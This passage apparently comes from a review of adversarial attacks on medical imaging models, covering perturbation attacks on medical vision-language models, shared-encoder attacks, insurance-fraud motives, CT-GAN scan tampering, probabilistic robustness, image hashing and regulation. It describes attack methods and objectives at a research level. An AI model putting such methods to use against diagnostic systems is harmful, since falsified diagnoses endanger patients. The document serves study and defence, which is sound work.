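Here σ is a small step and L is the loss, which the attacker calculates from the scores. Averaging over many patterns improves the estimate. The study's preferred patterns are smooth, which leaves fewer directions to search than changing every pixel separately.

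The attack changed more than 40% of the answers that MedGemma 4B, MedGemma 27B and Qwen3-VL-4B initially got right on radiology, pathology and ECG images. This figure excludes answers that were already wrong, so it is easier to interpret than many in the previous sections. The attack was weaker when it could change only brightness, so its success rate on X-rays, which are greyscale, may be lower than the overall figure.

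A perturbation made for one question may fail when a doctor words the question differently. In *SPARTA*, Hanif, Zaheer and colleagues (2026) therefore optimise the image against changing text as well. Their attack had an average success rate of 67% across three medical models and four datasets, compared with 62% for an existing method.

### Comparison with ordinary classifiers

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the best comparison at a known perturbation size in *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*. They trained an image-text matching model on MIMIC-CXR chest X-rays and reports, made it more robust with adversarial training, and tested it on three other datasets. The white-box attack used 20 PGD steps and ε = 1/255, presumably one grey level.

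The table compares their most robust version with two adversarially trained classifiers from the section on adversarial training. The last column gives the share of each model's AUC advantage over 0.5 that remained under attack.

| Model | Test images | Grey levels | Clean AUC | Attacked AUC | Advantage kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching model | ChestX-ray14 | 1 | 0.730 | 0.571 | 31% |
| ResNet-18 from the 2024 survey, trained at 4 levels | ChestX-ray14 | 1 | 0.736 | 0.659 | 67% |
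| Matching model | CheXpert | 1 | 0.876 | 0.724 | 60% |
| DenseNet-121 from Rao and colleagues | CheXpert | 4 | 0.876 | 0.807 | 82% |
| Matching model | PadChest | 1 | 0.639 | 0.562 | 45% |

The matching model lost more performance than the classifiers, even when the classifier was attacked with a larger perturbation. But this doesn't prove that matching images to text makes a model fragile. The ResNet-18 was trained against larger perturbations, and both classifiers were trained on labelled images from the dataset used for testing. The settings for the matching model's attack also list a small perturbation of the text, which an attacker with access only to the X-ray could not make.

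Dong and colleagues give no result for a medical matching model without adversarial training. An ordinary CLIP model averaged 2.69% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same budget, on 15 datasets mostly of everyday images. The undefended ResNet-18 in the 2024 survey also failed at one grey level. Neither kind of model is robust without a defence, but they can't be ranked because the tasks and measures differ.

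Text input can make a model's image analysis look more robust than it is. In *Assessing the adversarial robustness of multimodal medical AI systems*, classifiers that took both an X-ray and its report as input stayed accurate under moderate FGSM attacks and failed only under large perturbations. But the reports included conclusions such as "No acute pulmonary disease", so the models could often get the answer from the text.

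### Pre-training and shared encoders

None of these experiments isolates the effect of large-scale pre-training. Doing so would require training the same network with and without it, bringing both versions to similar clean accuracy, and attacking them at the same ε. The evidence so far shows only that pre-training alone, even on large collections of images and text, does not make a model robust.

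Pre-training does give attackers a possible shortcut when several products use the same public image encoder. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, attack the encoder f directly, without a diagnosis or a question. The aim is roughly to

maximise ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The altered image can then disrupt any task that relies on those embeddings. Pulfer and colleagues tested the effect on tasks including classification, retrieval and question answering. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025) reports similar damage to captioning and other tasks. In *As Firm As Their Foundations* (2024), images altered using a public CLIP encoder also fooled systems that used encoders of a different design. All three studies used general images.

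If two X-ray products use the same unmodified encoder and prepare images the same way, an altered X-ray produces the same distorted embedding in both. One product might still report the right diagnosis, because each processes the embedding with its own later layers. Fine-tuning the encoder changes the embedding, which could weaken the attack.

In *Cracks in Embeddings*, Mansur, Yadav and Mishra (2026) tested how distorted embeddings affect chest X-ray diagnosis. They kept four pre-trained image encoders unchanged, added small trainable networks to detect the 14 findings in ChestX-ray14, and attacked the combined models using only their outputs. The Boundary Attack caused the largest fall in AUC, 0.12. It starts with a large random change to the image and shrinks it while keeping the model's answer wrong. The attack has no fixed limit on the size of the change (ε), and they allowed only 80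 queries, so the final changes may still have been large.

Retraining only the small network on clean and altered images recovered up to 0.10 of the lost AUC, so a company might be able to reduce the damage without replacing a shared encoder. But the test reused the same altered images on the retrained network, and an attacker could compute new ones. The team also trained and attacked a separate network for each encoder, so the experiment doesn't show whether one altered X-ray would fool several products.

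## Whether anyone would attack a hospital's chest X-ray model

The experiments so far assume somebody wants to fool the model. In practice, an attack would require someone who has a reason to alter an X-ray, can reach the file, and has no easier way to get the same result.

### The money in a diagnosis

Finlayson and colleagues based their 2018 case for concern on the American health care payment system. The United States spent about $3.3 trillion on health care in 2016, and one study estimated that medical fraud cost up to $272 billion in 2011. Insurers pay doctors and hospitals according to codes that record each patient's diagnoses and treatments. Some providers choose codes that bring in more money than they are owed, a practice called upcoding, and insurers spend millions on staff and software to catch it.

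Finlayson and colleagues expected insurers to go further and demand that an algorithm confirm certain diagnoses before they pay. Anyone who could secretly influence the algorithm could then influence the payments.

Drug companies could have a similar motive to tamper with scans in clinical trials. Regulators increasingly accept measurements from medical images as evidence that a drug works, and one study put the median revenue of a cancer drug as high as $1.67 billion four years after approval. If a model measured the tumours, a company could perturb the scans to get the result it wanted. It could even release the images afterwards, because they would look normal.

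Some features of medicine would help an attacker. Specialists often disagree about borderline images, so a reviewer would find it hard to call the model's answer wrong if an attacker had altered only those. Many medical models are retrained versions of a few public networks, which makes transfer attacks easier. Hospitals are also slow to change their software, so a weakness in a model could last for years after its discovery. In 2013, most hospitals still recorded diagnoses with a coding system from 1978, although its successor had come out in 1990.

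The most detailed fraud scenario in the paper involves skin surgery. American dermatologists usually earn a fee for each procedure, and one in Florida received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary ones. If an insurer responded by requiring a model to confirm from every skin photograph that surgery was needed, a dishonest dermatologist could perturb photographs of borderline moles and keep getting paid. Finlayson and colleagues think chest X-rays are open to the same fraud, because a positive X-ray can justify a CT scan, a biopsy or an operation, all of which pay more.

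Most of the technical assumptions behind this scenario still hold in 2026. Undefended models fail under small perturbations, adversarial training gives only partial protection, and developers build on shared public networks.

The assumption about insurers is weaker. Finlayson (2019), in *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper*, wrote that he could not find any insurer or regulator that used image models for approvals. He therefore called attacks on imaging systems hypothetical, though he expected insurers and regulators to start using image models this way as more models won approval. The fraud argument applies only where a payment or an approval depends on the model's output. Fooling a model that a hospital uses only to reorder its radiologists' queue brings in no money.

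### From images to billing codes

*Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019), a policy article in *Science*, emphasizes billing more than images. Insurers were already using machine learning to screen claims, and providers were adjusting their claims to get them through.

One example came from the website of the Endocrine Society, a medical association. It advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers would probably reject that combination of codes. It told them to bill instead for the conditions that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure. Every code on the claim would be true, but the doctor would have chosen the input (the codes) to get a particular output (the insurer's approval).

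Finlayson suspected that many doctors who would never submit a fake image would accept practices such as rotating a real one slightly, or taking several and submitting the one most likely to succeed.

The second trick can be effective. Suppose a patient's condition is borderline, and each X-ray has a 30% chance of getting a "yes" from the insurer's model. If a clinic takes three X-rays and the results are independent, the chance that at least one gets a "yes" is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The clinic needs no gradient or surrogate model, and every image is genuine. Repeat X-rays of one patient would probably get similar scores, so the gain would be smaller.

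### Easier ways to cheat

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real system in which an attacker would have to keep the altered input indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example. Researchers often justify studying such alterations with the example of a subtly altered stop sign that a self-driving car fails to recognise. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker could knock the sign over instead, which takes no expertise and works on every car.

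An attacker in a hospital may have simpler options than an adversarial perturbation. Someone who can alter an X-ray file before the model reads it may also be able to replace it with another patient's X-ray or change the report afterwards. Neither method requires any knowledge of the model.

Access to the model is another obstacle. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) examines a published attack on a model that detects improper access to hospital patient records. The attack assumed that a doctor or nurse had white-box access to the model. Even the version with limited knowledge of the access log required the attacker to know roughly 24,700 entries from one week. A doctor who saw 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would know roughly 140. IT staff might have the necessary access, but they could bypass the model.

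That case involved access logs, but much the same applies to X-rays. Anyone able to copy the weights of a hospital's X-ray model may well be able to change its output directly. An outsider could send the model many slightly different images and learn from the answers, but Eykholt and colleagues found that such probing looks very different from normal use and can be detected with simple monitoring. A transfer attack, built on a surrogate model, avoids the probing, but it was much weaker in Bortsova's tests when the surrogate's design and training data differed from the target's.

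The attacker may also have to deceive a radiologist. Mangaokar, Pu and colleagues (2021) argue in *Jekyll* that an invisible perturbation is ineffective when a professional examines the image, because a healthy chest still looks healthy. But radiologists in Bernstein's experiment missed far more cancers when a sham AI had labelled the images normal, so the argument overstates the protection. In triage, the harm comes from the delay before anyone looks at the image.

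Experience outside medicine supports the critics. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) cite abundant evidence that real attackers use simple tactics against machine-learning systems, and say this is why security staff have not prioritised adversarial defences.

### When the sender is the attacker

Finlayson and colleagues argue that a cheat who swapped the file could be caught, because an X-ray is often as distinctive as a fingerprint. An insurer could compare a new X-ray with the patient's earlier ones, or search its records for the same chest under another name. Either check could catch a clinic that kept submitting the same pneumothorax X-ray for different patients. A perturbed X-ray passes both checks because its anatomy is unchanged.

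The objection about changing the report also depends on who owns the model. If a hospital runs its own model, an intruder may be able to change the output as easily as the input. But a clinic that sends X-rays to an insurer's model can change only the image, and it doesn't need to break in to do that because it took the image itself. Bortsova and colleagues point out that in fraud generally, the attacker is already inside the health care system.

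They suggest that developers take precautions if users have a motive to manipulate the model's output and could alter the input without anyone noticing. An insurer's approval model could easily meet both conditions. Radiologists usually have no reason to cheat their own hospital's triage model, though an intruder might have one.

These replies show why a fraudster might perturb an X-ray rather than swap the file, but they don't show that the altered image has to be indistinguishable from the original. The insurer's reviewer never sees the original, so the altered image only has to look like an ordinary X-ray of the right patient.

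A generated image can meet that standard too. Mangaokar and colleagues trained a GAN to add an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs to a healthy person's chest X-ray while keeping the features that identify the patient. The attack requires one image of the patient and no access to the model. It can also make the disease appear to progress realistically over several visits. In their user study, medical professionals accepted the added disease as real and could not tell the fake images from genuine ones.

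A perturbation still has the advantage of being easier for a fraudster to deny than a visible fake tumour. If a later scan shows no tumour, somebody has to explain why the earlier image showed one, whereas an error only in the model's answer looks like an ordinary AI mistake.

### Adding and removing lung cancer

The best-known demonstration of visible tampering used CT scans. *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that adds lung cancer to a scan or removes it. The program cuts a small cube out of the scanned lung, blanks its centre, and uses a GAN to fill the gap to match the surrounding tissue. It has separate GANs for adding and removing cancer, trained on cancerous nodules and healthy samples respectively. The program then matches the scan's natural noise and puts the cube back.

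The team also tested the network of a working hospital, with permission, and managed to intercept and alter CT scans there.

Three radiologists with two, five and seven years of experience then read 80 scans, without knowing that the team had altered 60 of them. A lung cancer model that had won a $1 million competition analyzed the same scans. The table counts patients and combines the three radiologists' readings.

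| Scans | Radiologists | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Real, no cancer | Called healthy in 30 of 30 readings | 10 of 10 |
| Real, with cancer | Found cancer in 29 of 30 | 10 of 10 |
| Cancer added | Diagnosed cancer in 89 of 90 | 30 of 30 |
| Cancer removed | Found no cancer in 81 of 90 | 26 of 30 |

The paper's text reports a higher success rate for removal, 95.8%, and describes the AI as completely fooled, but by these counts the AI still found cancer in four of the 30 patients. Either way, the alterations nearly always worked. The radiologists agreed that a third of the added cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy. Only one radiologist noticed anything odd, which was some noise near a removed nodule.

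Mirsky and colleagues then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans, half of them altered. Added cancers still fooled them 70% of the time and removed cancers 90% of the time, although the paper's introduction gives 60% and 87%. The radiologists also suspected that some genuine scans had been altered, and their confidence was low.

When the team made cruder edits by pasting nodules from other patients into ten scans, the one radiologist they asked identified all ten as fake, but also wrongly suspected three of ten genuine scans.

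Two months before Mirsky's paper appeared, Becker and colleagues altered mammograms with a GAN and judged that the technology was not yet good enough to make an attack imminent. Given Mirsky's results, they seem to have underestimated the technology, at least for CT.

Mirsky's added nodules were 14.4 mm wide on average, and a model that reports one is reading the image correctly, as with the altered mammograms. Unlike an adversarial perturbation, this kind of attack requires no knowledge of the model, and it also fools the radiologist. Adversarial training would not help, because it is meant to make a model follow visible signs of disease and ignore faint patterns.

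### Has it happened?

In March 2019, Finlayson and colleagues wrote in *Science* that advanced adversarial attacks had "yet to be found" in health care, although simpler manipulation of claims was very common. Seven years later, researchers still describe the threat as a possibility. In August 2026, Pal and colleagues wrote in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* that an attack could "theoretically" hide a disease from a model, set off false alerts or change a patient's risk estimate. Mirsky's interception of CT scans in a real hospital was an authorised test.

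A lack of known cases is weaker evidence that this kind of attack doesn't happen than it would be for most crimes. A perturbed X-ray looks unaltered, and the model's wrong answer looks like one of its ordinary errors. Unless the hospital has kept a trustworthy record of the original image, an investigator has nothing to compare the altered one with. Some attackers would reveal themselves, however. Mirsky and colleagues describe a blackmailer who alters a few scans and demands payment to say which ones.

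Finlayson doubted that many people would use adversarial attacks to hurt patients. He compared them to attacks on pacemakers, which researchers had known about for more than a decade but few people seemed motivated to carry out. Fraud is a more plausible motive because it makes money and doesn't require wishing anyone harm.

### Ordinary variation against the worst case

Even if attacks are possible, defending against them may not be worthwhile. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) argue that many threats are too unlikely to justify a robust model or have better solutions outside machine learning, though they also identify cases where a robust model is necessary.

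As a hypothetical example, suppose a group of hospitals sees 2,000 patients with a pneumothorax each year, and adversarial training lowers the model's sensitivity by one percentage point. The model then misses 20 more patients every year. Suppose an attack would hide 50 cases from the standard model, and the adversarially trained model would catch 40 of them. Adversarial training then prevents more missed cases than it causes only if such attacks happen more than once every two years on average. If it did not lower sensitivity, even a rare attack would justify it.

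Every patient's image is subject to ordinary variation, because patients move, exposure settings differ and hospitals replace their machines. Finlayson wrote that adversarial attacks were "nowhere close" to the biggest concern. His list of main worries about medical AI began with models being used on data unlike their training data and models learning misleading patterns.

Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, propose a measure that suits this view. Robust accuracy depends on whether an attack can find any harmful change within the budget. Probabilistic robustness is the share of random changes that the model handles correctly:

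R(x, γ) = probability that f(x + δ) = y, for random δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ γ

Here x is the image, y its true label, f the model and γ the largest change allowed. The tester must also choose how to draw δ, for example as random noise or a change in brightness.

Suppose a tester makes 10,000 random variants of one X-ray and the model is right on 9,990 of them. Its probabilistic robustness for that image is about 99.9%. PGD might still find one of the rare harmful changes, and the image would then count as a failure in a test of robust accuracy. Both results would be correct, because probabilistic robustness describes the risk from random changes, while robust accuracy describes the risk from someone who searches for the worst case.

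In Bortsova's chest X-ray tests, adversarial attacks seriously harmed model performance, but the same pixel changes had almost no effect when their positions were shuffled.

Random testing also can't rule out an attack. If a model makes no errors on 1,000 random variants, the tester can be 95% confident that it fails on less than about 0.3% of such variants. An attacker needs only one variant that causes an error, and those variants may be too rare for random testing to find.

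In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues measured the probabilistic robustness of two networks that sort microscope images of bowel tissue into nine classes. They tested the networks under six kinds of ordinary image damage. The ResNet-18 was 90.68% accurate on clean images. The table shows some of the results on damaged images.

| Image damage | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 40.20% | 40.74% |
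| Poor focus | 66.03% | 72.32% |
| Changed brightness, first direction | 62.84% | 67.91% |
| Changed brightness, second direction | 76.83% | 77.03% |
| Changed colour saturation | 77.03% | 76.89% |

Blur did the most harm, and the ResNet-50's higher accuracy on clean images did not always make it more robust. The percentages depend on how strong each kind of damage was, which the paper does not report. They also seem to include images that the models misclassified even when undamaged, since the definition compares each answer with the true label. The study ran no adversarial attack, so it doesn't show that ordinary variation matters more than the worst case. Results from coloured tissue slides are also weak evidence of how a chest X-ray model would respond to a new scanner.

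The chest X-ray studies in earlier sections give some evidence on ordinary variation. Xu's undefended model often changed its answer when the team slightly blurred, rotated or brightened an X-ray, and some of Cohen's models failed to recognise infiltration in another dataset's images, largely because of differences in labelling. Neither test isolates the effect of a different exposure setting or machine.

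### Proving that an image is unchanged

A hospital worried about tampering can check whether the file has changed instead of making the model more robust. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and changing one pixel by one grey level produces a completely different string. Comparing hashes therefore detects a perturbation too small for any radiologist to see as easily as it detects a swapped file.

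Finlayson and colleagues recommend that imaging machines calculate and store a hash of each image when they capture it. Someone can recalculate the hash before a model reads the image, or during a later investigation, and compare it with the stored one. The stored hash has to be somewhere an attacker can't change it, or they could replace it along with the image.

A digital signature adds proof of where the image came from. The machine signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that this machine produced this exact file. The DICOM standard allows signatures. As of 2019, some suppliers offered the feature, but Mirsky and colleagues had not seen a hospital imaging network use it. A signature also helps only if the software that opens the image verifies it.

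The same team recommended encrypting images sent between machines. A supplier with more than 2,000 installations told them that its hospitals did not do this because it was "not common practice". Another option is to add a watermark, a hidden signal that tampering would damage. But watermarks add noise to the image, and Mirsky and colleagues found no medical product that used them.

The table shows which kinds of manipulation each check could catch, assuming that the machine itself is honest.

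| Manipulation | Requires knowledge of the model | Identity check | Hash or signature from capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping in another patient's X-ray | No | Catches it | Catches it, if the record links the hash to the patient |
| Drawing in a disease | No | Misses it if the anatomy still matches | Catches it |
| Adding a perturbation | Yes, or a good surrogate | Misses it | Catches it |
| Submitting the best of several real X-rays | No, though it helps | Misses it | Misses it, unless the insurer requires every image |
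| Changing the report | No | Misses it | Misses it, unless the system signs reports too |

Shrinking an X-ray to 224 pixels or converting it from 12 bits to 8 changes its hash, so the check has to use the original file, before the model's software prepares it. Hashing also cannot detect an attack that takes place before capture, such as a patch on a camera lens.

A clinic might tamper with its own X-ray machine. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that an independent third party could process the raw images to guard against dishonest providers and insurers. They also propose extending the American rules for clinical laboratories, which already regulate how staff handle samples, to medical data. They admit that standardising such measures across the health system would be an immense challenge.

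### What regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats tampering mainly as part of cybersecurity. The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) gives manufacturers nonbinding recommendations on how to design and label their devices and which security documents to submit before sale. The FDA issued it on February 3, 2026, to replace a June 2025 version. DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA classed the revision as an update for minor policy changes or technical clarifications, made to match new quality management rules.

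The FDA's separate January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices deals with adversarial inputs more directly. It lists model evasion, in which someone crafts or alters an input to cause a wrong prediction, among the threats manufacturers should consider.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the measures must include ways to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples, which the article mentions by name. It also calls for resilience to errors and faults in the system's surroundings, which is closer to the concern about ordinary variation. A 2026 amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system.

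Article 15 sets no perturbation budget or minimum robust accuracy, so a manufacturer has to decide whether to test its X-ray model against changes of one grey level or eight, and whether to assume the attacker has the model's weights. The phrase "unauthorised third parties" also fits a hacker better than a clinic that is authorised to submit images but alters them first, which is the attacker Finlayson and colleagues mainly had in mind.
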